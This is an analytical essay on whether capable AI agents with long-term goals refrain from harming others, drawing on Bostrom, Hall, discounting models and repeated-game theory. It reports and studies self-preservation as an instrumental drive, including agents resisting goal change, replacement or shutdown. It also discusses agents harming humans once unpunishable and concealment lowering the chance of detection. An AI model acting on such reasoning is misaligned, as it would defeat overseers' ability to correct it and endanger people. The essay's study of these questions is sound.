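# Do capable agents with long-term goals avoid harming others, and can growth serve as their guiding value?

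## The two claims and the ideas needed to test them

Philosophers and economists have long asked whether power and intelligence make an agent dangerous to those weaker than itself. An agent, in this sense, is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome: a person, a company, a state or a computer program. The question has become more pressing with artificial intelligence, because engineers may one day build agents far more capable than any human being, and it is tempting to suppose that cleverer agents would also be better behaved. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption in how people think about AI. Some writers have stated it openly and given reasons for it. Their argument is a chain:

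1. More capable agents plan further ahead.
2. Harming others brings a short-term gain and a larger long-term loss.
3. So capable agents with long-term goals tend not to harm others.

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall comes close to this claim in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He writes that "Lying, cheating, and stealing are profitable only in the very short term", and that the smarter an agent is, the likelier it is to understand this. A machine with no fixed lifespan also has more future to plan for than a mortal, and more time for an old crime to be discovered. *Golden Rule and AGI* goes further and asks whether making AI agents smarter might be enough to make them safe. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, a forum essay, grants that grabbing resources may win in the short run, but argues that an AI planning over centuries would keep other forms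 of life around as insurance against disasters it cannot foresee.

Hall's economic evidence for the second premise is a 2006 World Bank survey. In high-income countries, the average person's share of national wealth was $439,063, of which $353,339 was intangible wealth such as education, institutions and the rule of law. Natural resources made up about 2 percent, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. Most of a rich country's wealth is therefore hard to carry off, and plunder would destroy much of it. This is a fair point about societies, but it doesn't show that a thief in a lawless country ends up poorer than his honest neighbours, which is closer to what the premise needs.

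Hall, one of the most optimistic defenders of the second premise, also makes it depend on which other agents are present and what they can do. In his talk *Ethics for Machines*, he says that honesty becomes more advantageous as the number of intelligent minds around an agent grows, because they are then more likely to discover its cheating and punish it. He concedes in the book that AIs may differ in ability much more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to return favours.

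The second claim is that growth can serve as the value that both guides a capable agent and limits what it will do to others. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed one such principle. *Growth* means a sustained increase in something, so what the value implies depends largely on what is growing and whose it is. A bakery can grow by ruining the bakery across the street while the town's supply of bread stays the same. An agent that values the growth of its own capabilities can likewise gain by harming others. One that values the growth of intelligence in general is more like a town councillor, who has some reason to want both bakeries open but perhaps no reason to care who works in them.

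### What counts as harm

Harm here covers death, injury, taking what others have, coercing them, and displacing them. Displacement happens when one party uses up or occupies what another depends on, and it requires no hostility. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* repeats the common observation that humans never hated gorillas but pushed them close to extinction by destroying their habitat. Hall's arguments are mostly about lying, cheating and stealing, where the deceived party may find out and retaliate. Humans had no agreement with the gorillas to break, and it is much less obvious what long-term loss the people who displaced them suffered.

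The conclusion of the chain is also only about a tendency, as its defenders are usually careful to say. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay that compares AI with rival species and rival firms, argues that catastrophe is far less likely than cooperation, avoidance or indifference, but expressly does not rule it out. Even a strong tendency to avoid harm gives little comfort where a single lapse would be irreversible. Suppose an agent has a 99 percent chance of refraining from serious harm on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance that it does no serious harm over 100 occasions is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

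### Goals, and what intelligence does to them

Most of the modern discussion starts from two theses that *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), presents together. Both rely on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a person may want to hear music. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with something else, as the same person may want money for a concert ticket.

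The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Of two equally skilled chemists, one may want to cure a disease and the other to poison a reservoir. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, which people on both sides of the argument sometimes forget. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates of AI safety wrongly infer that an unfriendly AI is likely from the fact that it is possible. That criticism seems right, but the possibility alone is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness.

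*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, just as drivers heading for different cities all want fuel. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. The argument for the first is typical. An agent whose goal concerns the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal may behave harmfully for such reasons unless its designers take care to prevent it. Later researchers proved theorems about power-seeking in simplified models.

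Three of Bostrom's five entries are forms of growth: in intelligence, technology and resources. Almost any capable agent would therefore have some reason to pursue growth as a means. But the second claim requires growth to be the final goal, or at least to govern the agent's other goals, and to restrain the agent as well as motivate it.

The first claim could be true even if both theses are, because the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't specify which means are shared, and restraint might be one of them. Bostrom is more pessimistic. He argues roughly that if final goals can be anything, and nearly every goal gives an agent reason to gather resources, then an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to take what others need. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that earlier philosophers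 used the same form of argument to reach hopeful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, agents with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever they want, so each has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. Rawls argued that people with quite different ideas of a good life would all want certain basic goods, and so would agree on rules protecting everyone's share. Sharadin himself thinks Bostrom's pessimistic version fails on the leading accounts of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes the related objection that the case for amoral machines is strong about which goal a machine ends up with but weak about how it pursues that goal.

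Kant's reason applies only to "limited" agents, who will need help at some point, so an agent that outgrew this need would lose the reason. The two theses therefore leave the first claim open. An agent with an alien final goal could still find that leaving others alone is the best way to pursue it. Whether it does depends on its circumstances, so the argument has to be about those circumstances.

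A different argument linking intelligence to good behaviour holds that reason reveals moral truth, which then moves the agent to follow it. The philosopher Leonard Dung considers two versions in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* In the first, moral reasoning is bound up with reasoning in general, so a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field, would also excel at ethics. Dung replies that it might excel at ethics and not care. If it wants only paperclips, it has no reason by its own lights to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. The second version adds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Dung answers that this doctrine is about what to call a moral judgement. A machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, though its statement would not count as a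 sincere moral judgement. He leaves open whether some abilities can only be learned by a system with particular goals. If so, the orthogonality thesis would need to be qualified. The argument from moral truth can be set aside here because the first claim is supposed to hold even for an agent that is indifferent to morality.

### Restraint and concern

*Restraint* means refraining from harm because the agent would lose more than it gained by causing it. *Concern* means valuing the welfare of others for its own sake. A driver who slows down for a speed camera shows restraint, while one who slows down because children play in the street shows concern. An observer usually couldn't tell the two drivers apart, but the first would speed up if the camera broke.

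Others have made the same distinction in different terms. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Joshua Fox separated "instrumental" from "axiomatic" benevolence and argued that superintelligence guarantees neither. Instrumental benevolence comes from other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may not have over a superintelligence. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is the extreme case. It may cooperate with humanity for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but it turns on humanity as soon as it expects to get more digits that way, even though nothing else about it has changed.

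Writers who support the first claim do not always distinguish restraint from concern. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* begins with the insurance argument, which is a case for restraint, and then suggests that an AI might come to see its own striving to survive in every living thing and protect them all as part of itself. That would be much closer to concern, and the insurance argument does not support it, because insuring something does not make people care about it for its own sake.

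A dominant party that doesn't fear punishment may still show restraint because it has an *encompassing interest*, a stake in the future output of those it can take from. A landlord whose rent is a third of the harvest loses a third of whatever he prevents his tenants from growing, so he has a reason to leave them their seed corn. He keeps this stake only as long as he has no more profitable use for the land.

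Bargains could also protect the weaker side, but they face the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side could later gain by breaking its promise. Suppose a homeowner offers to pay a roofer when the roof is finished. Once it is finished, he does better by keeping the money. If there are no courts and the roofer foresees this, she never starts, and both lose a deal they wanted. When one party is weak and the other is gaining power, the promise may be that the party gaining power won't harm the weak one.

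According to Bostrom, an agent that can rewrite its own goals and let others inspect them, as few humans can, could make keeping its promises a final goal so that partners would trust it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes a stronger AI that can read a paperclip-maker's code and orders it to adopt the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. If the paperclip-maker refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will reward it with a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker obeys because this results in more paperclips. Restraint can thus lead an agent to acquire a goal that it then holds for its own sake, though both cases require more transparency than humans have with one another.

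### How much the future counts

The first claim weighs gains now against losses later, so it needs a way to compare them. Economists use a *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period from now counts relative to the same payoff now. A child who would give up two sweets tomorrow to get one today has a δ of about 0.5 or less. A payoff two periods away is multiplied by δ², and so on.

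Take an agent that receives 1 in every period, starting now, without end. The stream is worth V = 1 + δ + δ² + … to it today. After the first payment what remains is the same stream one period late, so V = 1 + δV, which gives

V = 1/(1 − δ).

The endless stream is worth 2 at δ = 0.5 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Suppose a shopkeeper can earn 1 a week honestly, or cheat everyone for 10 this week and lose all her customers for good. At δ = 0.5 she cheats, since 10 is more than 2, but at δ = 0.99 cheating would mean giving up 100 to get 10. Her choice switches at δ = 0.9, where the honest stream is worth exactly 10.

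The first claim is most persuasive here because we assume that customers find out and leave. Discounting gives weight to later gains and losses without favouring honesty, so if the harm brought a lasting gain, a more patient agent would have more reason to cause it.

A low δ also does not make an agent harmless. Bostrom asks whether an agent that discounts heavily would at some point stop expanding through space. It would not. A probe launched 100 million years from now is worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources the launch will use, because the same factor shrinks both. Discounting therefore doesn't make the launch any less attractive when the date arrives.

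Patience is easy to confuse with two other quantities. The *goal horizon* is how far into the future the outcomes an agent cares about reach. A tenant who leaves in June may care about the boiler equally in every month until then and not at all in July. He is perfectly patient, but his goal horizon is short. The *task horizon* is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a system succeeds at half of the bookkeeping jobs that take a trained bookkeeper two hours, its task horizon is two hours at 50 percent. The system may do the accounts very well without caring whether the firm exists next year, because the task horizon measures only what it can do.

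The first premise of the chain, that more capable agents plan further ahead, can mean any of these. Hall gives the example of an early chess program that takes a pawn with its queen because it has not searched one move further, to where the queen is lost. A program that searches deeper avoids the blunder, but its goal is still to win the game. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man plans his life with care but is wholly indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational, but Bostrom argues that he could still be intelligent, since he may predict and plan as well as anyone. If Bostrom is right, the same probably holds for indifference to next year or the next century, and an agent could then foresee the distant bad consequences of harming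 others in full detail and give them no weight.

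## Whether greater intelligence brings longer planning

An agent may foresee distant effects, finish long tasks or care about distant outcomes, and the discount factor δ depends only on how much it cares. Suppose a factory owner can save 10 today by dumping waste in a river, and is certain that this will cost her 30 in a lawsuit twenty years from now. At δ = 0.9 a year, the lawsuit counts today as 30 × 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.6, so she dumps the waste. At δ = 0.99 it counts as about 24.5, which is more than she would save, so she doesn't dump it.

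The patient owner's decision does depend on her forecast. If she wrongly puts the chance of a lawsuit at one in five, its expected cost falls to 4.9 and she dumps the waste. Greater intelligence could correct this mistake and so make her more careful. A better forecast would not change the impatient owner's choice, because she has made no mistake.

The best-known measurements of AI progress on long tasks are about ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success. METR's January 2026 table, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *EconEvals* (2025) tested models on setting prices over 100 rounds in a market where demand kept shifting. Newer models scored higher, by about 18 percentage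 points a year on the hardest version. But the experimenters had told the models to maximise profit, so the scores show how well the models pursued a goal they were given.

### Intelligence and patience in humans

Psychologists measure human patience by offering choices such as $100 today or $200 in a year. They call the tendency to take the smaller, earlier sum *delay discounting*. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) pooled 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discounted less, with an average correlation of −0.23. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the more patient about 57 percent of the time. The link was weaker in studies where chance decided whether participants received their payoffs. Shamosh and Gray found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

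Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) point out in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* that more than half of those studies were of children, and most of the rest were of special groups such as psychiatric patients. They used data on 1,206 healthy adults aged 22 to 37, who took 11 cognitive tests and chose between immediate and delayed sums of imaginary money, with delays of up to ten years. General intelligence correlated with patience at 0.21 for a delayed $200 and 0.25 for a delayed $40,000, close to the earlier result. For the individual tests that correlated significantly with patience, the average correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.12 after they adjusted for income and education. That adjustment may be too strict, since intelligence helps people gain both.

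*Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review by Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), reports correlations between about 0.17 and 0.31 in other large studies. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that the relationship between cognitive ability and preferences such as patience was partly specific to each country.

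Patience is related to intelligence but partly distinct from it. In *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) examined the DNA of 134,935 people. The genetic influences on steep discounting overlapped with those on lower intelligence (the genetic correlation between discounting and intelligence was −0.39). But many of the genetic links between discounting and health or behaviour remained after the researchers removed the genetic influences shared with intelligence, education and mental control.

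The first premise has some support among humans, though the correlation is modest. It need not carry over to machines, for several reasons. One is that the tests partly measure arithmetic. If a bank will lend to you at 5 percent and an experimenter offers 50 percent for waiting a year, you should wait however impatient you are, because you can borrow against the money and spend it today. Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, based one of their scores on a similar idea, counting only the questions where simple interest made waiting the better choice. Some intelligent people may do the sum correctly without caring more about the future than others do.

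The correlation between intelligence and patience in humans also seems to depend on how human minds work. Keidel and colleagues discuss prefrontal cortex activity and working memory, which helps a person keep a future reward in mind while a present one tempts them. In Basile and Toplak's sample of 99 students, mental control and a disposition to think about the future together accounted for the link so well that intelligence no longer predicted patience. Engineers can set an AI's patience separately from its intelligence. In many programs that learn by trial and reward, a programmer chooses the discount factor, the weight given to future rewards, before training starts, and the same algorithm will run with 0.5 or 0.99. Humans also want similar things, whereas builders of AI could choose from a much wider range of goals, so a correlation among humans is weak evidence about AI.

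### What language models choose

Researchers have also put these money questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the results conflict. All the models in *LLM economicus?* (2024) discounted the future more steeply than humans do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues instead found discount rates three to eight times lower than the human rate. They used a *hyperbolic* formula, in which a reward delayed by d days keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the discount rate. At the human rate of k = 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. At k = 0.004, within the models' range, it is worth about $71.

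A hyperbolic discounter has no single δ, because its impatience is greatest over short delays. For example, an agent with k = 0.1 per period might have an opportunity to cause a harm that brings it a gain of 10 at once and a loss of 15 ten periods later. Twenty periods before the opportunity, it values the gain at 3.33 and the loss at 3.75, so it plans to refrain. When the opportunity arrives, it values the gain at 10 and the loss at 7.5, so it goes ahead. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that this type of curve fits the choices of larger models better, and concludes that they place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone doesn't establish this, because the weight also depends on k. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 a month values a reward five years away at 14 percent of its face value, but one with k = 1 a month values it at less than 2 percent.

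It is also doubtful that these answers reveal stable preferences. Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delays and rewards in the orderly way that discounting requires. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model said that it had no use for money and had estimated a typical human's answer. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is plausible for a system trained on human writing.

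Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Only money that arrived by the deadline, which was one to five years away, would count. The small model the researchers studied most closely chose the useless ten-year option about half the time, while the leading commercial models chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. More capable models were better at choosing the option that fit a given time horizon, which is again a matter of ability.

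The researchers could also shift the small model's preference directly. Adding a signal to its internal activity as it ran multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and the reverse signal pushed it towards short-term answers. They call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model, but it would be surprising if patience could be adjusted this way and were still simply a by-product of intelligence.

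### How an AI system could acquire long-term goals

AI systems may still come to have long-term goals because people want them to. The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that telling a system what to do in every situation would be impractical. It is easier to give it a broad objective, as a lawyer asks a mechanic to fix an odd noise without explaining how. Many of the objectives that users and firms want to delegate are long-term, such as managing a pension fund, which a system that cared only about this week would do badly.

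Training could have the same effect. If developers reward a system for finishing long projects, training strengthens whatever leads it to give up an easy early success for a larger one at the end. Thompson adds that a system may learn a goal its designers never intended, which works well in training and leads to different behavior after release. But a system can earn the reward for a month-long project by caring about that month, and it gains nothing extra by caring about the next century. Training might still produce a goal with no end date, since "increase profits" is simpler than "increase profits until the 30th".

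Competition gives firms some reason to build AI systems that care about the distant future. A firm whose AI pursues a ten-year plan might beat one whose human managers make the plan and whose AI does only the next task, especially if the managers plan slowly or poorly. But an architect can put up a building that lasts a century with bricklayers who care only about this week's wages. As long as humans can easily divide long plans into short jobs, firms have less competitive reason to build such systems. Some researchers would deliberately build systems that care only about the near term, though Thompson thinks this could backfire.

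This gives the first premise some support as a forecast about the AI industry. People will probably trust more capable systems with longer tasks, and some of those systems may acquire longer-term goals as a result. More intelligent systems would then plan further ahead because of what people ask for and reward, and the pattern might not hold if people asked for something else.

### The argument from lifespan

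Thompson also expects a digital superintelligence to be patient because, as Hall pointed out, a machine has no fixed lifespan. It can keep backup copies of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future, and Thompson expects it to give future outcomes far more weight than a human would. In his model, even a superintelligence that nobody can punish or escape leaves people enough to keep producing if it gives the future enough weight.

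But having a long future is different from caring about it. People plant oaks that they will never sit under, and a system built to answer today's question could stay on a server for a thousand years without having any goals for that time. Backups also protect mainly against accidents, and help less if the owner decides to replace the system, retrain it to pursue different goals, or shut it down.

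Let h be the chance in each period that one of these things happens, and suppose that the agent gets nothing it values afterwards. A payoff one period away then counts for δ if the agent is still there with its goals intact, which has probability 1 − h, and for nothing otherwise. The agent therefore acts on an effective discount factor of

δ(1 − h).

With δ = 0.99 and h = 0.4, this is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. At 0.59, the shopkeeper's honest stream is worth only about 2.5, so she would now cheat for 10, though she stayed honest at 0.99. She still cares about the future as much as before. With the same δ, she would stay honest only if h were below about 9 percent.

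The length of a period makes a large difference. If the 40 percent risk is spread over a year and the shopkeeper trades weekly, her chance of surviving any one week is about 99 percent. Her effective factor is then about 0.98 and the honest stream is worth about 51, so she stays honest. A risk of replacement therefore weakens restraint most when the penalty for harm comes late. Present systems are usually replaced soon. For example, the models that *EconEvals* tested included three generations of Google's Gemini Pro, all released between May 2024 and November 2025.

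The formula also assumes that replacement ends everything the agent cares about. An agent that wants paperclips loses little if its successor also wants paperclips, so h should count only successors with other goals. The agent's conduct may also affect h. For example, if misbehaviour makes shutdown more likely, the agent has an extra reason to behave.

### Whether the long view would arrive in time

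The forum essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* accepts that short-term thinking could be dangerous. It assumes that evolution will favour the superintelligences best at surviving. One that identifies narrowly with its own hardware and instructions would compete ruthlessly and might win "within ten-year spans". But over very long periods its hardware, software and tasks would all change, and only its striving to survive would stay the same. A superintelligence that lasted might therefore come to identify with all life, which would also act as insurance for it, much as *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* suggests. The author presents this as a possibility and is unsure of it.

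However, ruthless systems gain their advantage earlier. Suppose that restrained systems start with nine times the resources of ruthless ones, but grow them by 20 percent a year while the ruthless systems grow theirs by 50 percent. The two groups are about level after ten years, and after twenty the ruthless systems have nearly ten times as much. If they use that advantage to eliminate their rivals, no restrained systems will be left for evolution to favour, however well they would have done over the following million years.

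The author answers that a superintelligence will largely direct its own evolution, so it might see the better strategy in advance and skip the ruthless stage. One commenter remarks that a superintelligence will already have thought about the long term more deeply than any human. The author agrees, and adds that the most dangerous systems are therefore the ones that come just before superintelligence, which may be enormously capable without having thought far ahead. The author advises encouraging those early systems to simulate centuries ahead and consider identifying with all life.

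A system that can simulate the coming centuries has foresight, but it must also care about what it foresees. Even with a yearly discount factor of δ = 0.99, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about 1/23,000 of its value, so the insurance argument needs an agent that hardly discounts at all. People are also more likely to replace early systems than later ones. With a 40 percent yearly risk of replacement, even a benefit ten years away would count for only about half a percent of its value. A system that already identified with all life might not mind being replaced, because life would go on without it. But according to the essay, long-term thinking leads to that identification, so the identification can't also be what makes an early system patient.

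## When others can retaliate: restraint in repeated dealings

If a capable agent cares about the distant future, the first claim depends on its second premise, that harming others loses the agent more in the long run than it gains at first. This is most plausible when the victims can retaliate. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), made an early version of the argument about people living without a government. He thought such people were roughly equal, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger.

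In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers a "Foole" who sees no reason to keep a promise when he would gain by breaking it. The Foole accepts that people call breaking promises unjust, but asks why someone who must look after his own survival should care, especially if breaking a promise would win him a kingdom and put him beyond anyone's power to hurt him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive among enemies without allies. If a man's allies learn that he thinks it reasonable to cheat them, they will throw him out. They might keep him by mistake, but he can't count on that, so breaking the promise was unwise even if it turns out well. Hobbes also thinks that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that success would teach others to do the same to the new king.

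This argument works well against a Foole who announces his principles, but a careful cheat would keep quiet. He only has to judge how likely his allies are to find out. If he gains 10 by breaking the promise and would lose 100 if expelled, cheating benefits him on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. In Hobbes's example, the allies are about as clever as the cheat, so their mistakes are hard for him to predict. An agent much cleverer than its allies might predict their mistakes quite well.

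### When honesty pays

Economists study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two merchants, Anna and Ben, live in different towns and swap sealed crates. Each can send goods or an empty crate. If both send goods, each earns R = 3. If only one cheats, the cheater earns T = 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns P = 1. In a single exchange, Anna does better by cheating whatever Ben does, since she gets 5 instead of 3 if he is honest and 1 instead of 0 if he isn't. The same is true of Ben, so both cheat and earn 1 when they could have earned 3.

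The result can change if they trade every month with no fixed end. Suppose each sends goods until the other cheats, and from then on sends only empty crates. If Anna stays honest, she earns R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) to her today. If she cheats, she earns T this month and P in every later month. Honesty is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

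δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 to Anna and cheating is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7. Ben's threat is also believable, because once he expects only empty crates from Anna, he would lose by sending her a full one.

This is the best argument for the second premise. Anna doesn't need to care about Ben at all, and it makes no difference whether she wants the money for her children or for paperclips.

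Other people can strengthen the argument, as Hobbes's allies do. Suppose Anna trades with ten merchants, and all of them stop sending her goods if she cheats one. By cheating one merchant, she gains 2 at once but loses 20 in every later month, so she stays honest at any δ above about 0.09. This supports Hall's view that honesty is more beneficial when more minds are watching. But her reputation protects the merchants much less if she cheats all ten in the same month, because she then gains 20 at once for the same later loss, and the threshold is 0.5 again.

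### The conditions that make retaliation work

Four conditions do most of the work in this argument:

1. The parties keep dealing with each other.
2. The victim, or someone else who will act, detects the harm.
3. The punishment hurts.
4. The cheat can't leave with the gains.

Patience does little to prevent cheating when the merchants are unlikely to trade again. If each month has only a 40 percent chance of leading to another exchange, even a perfectly patient Anna has an effective δ of 0.4, and cheats. A known final month also undermines cooperation. Both merchants will cheat in that month, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. But Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that cooperation can survive in a long game with a fixed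 end if the players are slightly unsure of each other's motives.

Detection is rarely certain, since Ben may blame the carrier for an empty crate. Let q be the chance that he detects Anna's cheating each time. Cheating once gains her T − R now. With probability q it also costs her R − P in every later month, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. She stays honest if the gain is no larger than q times that loss, which gives

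δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

With the same payoffs, this simplifies to 1/(1 + q):

| Chance of detection | δ needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

Greater intelligence may help an agent see that it will probably be caught, as Hall expects, but it may also help the agent hide what it does. If Anna becomes more patient but also better at concealment, so that her δ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and q falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, she goes from honest to dishonest.

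Ben can also make the opposite mistake and punish Anna when she was honest. If one honest month in twenty looks like cheating, permanent punishment will end their trade after 20 months on average. Patient players can often do better with more careful punishments. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which they can reach any outcome that would be possible with perfect detection. The main condition is roughly that one player's cheating leaves different evidence from another's, so the players can work out whom to punish.

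The punishment hurts less when P, what the cheat earns afterwards, is higher. If Anna could earn 2.5 a month without Ben's goods, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If she could earn 3, she would lose nothing from the punishment and no δ below 1 would be enough, so any restraint would need another basis. Shorter punishments also deter less. If Ben sends empty crates for only two months and then forgives her, Anna needs a δ of at least 0.62.

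The fourth condition fails if Anna can find a new partner every month who has never heard of her. She then earns 5 a month by cheating instead of 3 by being honest, and the more patient she is, the more attractive cheating becomes. A single very large temptation may have a similar effect. If cheating would bring her 201 in one month instead of 5, she needs a δ of at least 0.99 to resist, even though Ben will certainly find out and never trust her again. The Foole's kingdom is an even stronger temptation, because whoever wins it gains a large prize and has less reason to fear punishment.

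### Unequal and extortionate bargains

Even when all four conditions hold, meeting the threshold means only that honest trade can last. Two very patient merchants could also cheat each other forever, because neither gains by being the only one to send goods. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An endlessly repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen 1992), a result known as the *folk theorem*. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version for two players, if both are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any possible combination of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. For Anna and Ben, that guaranteed amount is 1.

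Suppose both send goods in odd months, but in even months Ben sends goods and Anna sends an empty crate. If either deviates, both cheat from then on. Anna then averages 4 a month and Ben 1.5. Ben is badly treated but still does better than the 1 he would get by refusing. His patience keeps the exploitation going. The arrangement lasts if both have a δ of at least about 0.84, but at δ = 0.6 Ben would break it, even though the two could still have traded as equals.

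Anna can get an unequal share without any agreement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix how the gains from cooperation are divided. In one, Anna looks only at the previous month. If both were honest, she is honest again with probability 11/13. If only Ben cheated, she is honest with probability 1/2, and if only she cheated, with probability 7/26. If both cheated, she always cheats again. Over a long series, her average exceeds 1 by three times as much as Ben's does, whatever he tries. Ben earns most by being honest every month, which gives him about 1.91 and Anna about 3.73, so if he cheats to punish her, he lowers his own average too.

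Anna can't take everything, because as her share grows, Ben's best payoff falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson add that Ben can resist if he realises that she might change her strategy. He can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, accepting a loss in the meantime. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing won't get him better terms.

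Extortioners also do badly against one another, because they soon end up cheating every month. *Leviathan* makes a similar point about the usurper, who teaches others to usurp. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) considers whether extortioners could prosper by recognising their opponents, and predicts that the advantage would be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to counteract it. Poor results between extortioners are less of a deterrent when there is only one, because it never has to play against a copy of itself.

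Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had sixty students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous and let the student earn at least as much as the program. The extortionate programs always earned more than the students they played, but those students cooperated in only 34 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent for students facing generous programs. The generous programs therefore earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Students who withheld cooperation gave up some of their own earnings to punish the program. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10 percent less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

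However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that this resistance has limits. They repeated the experiment with 256 students, told some that they were playing a computer, and let some play for 500 rounds. When students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 a round and generosity 2.26. In the other three versions, extortion did no better than generosity. People seem less willing to give up earnings to get fairness from a machine, and they gradually learn that they earn more by giving in. Extortion therefore failed in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment largely because the students cared about something besides their own earnings. Opponents who cared only about money and understood the game would have given in.

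### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

The folk theorem does not determine which of the many possible outcomes intelligent players will reach. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied this question at a British university. Students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play repeated games for money. The researchers put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling them why. Each student played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners. After every round, a game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ.

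Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, the higher scorers' rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower scorers' rate stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues estimate that by the last few games, about 4 percent of the higher scorers and 44 percent of the lower scorers were using a strategy of always cheating.

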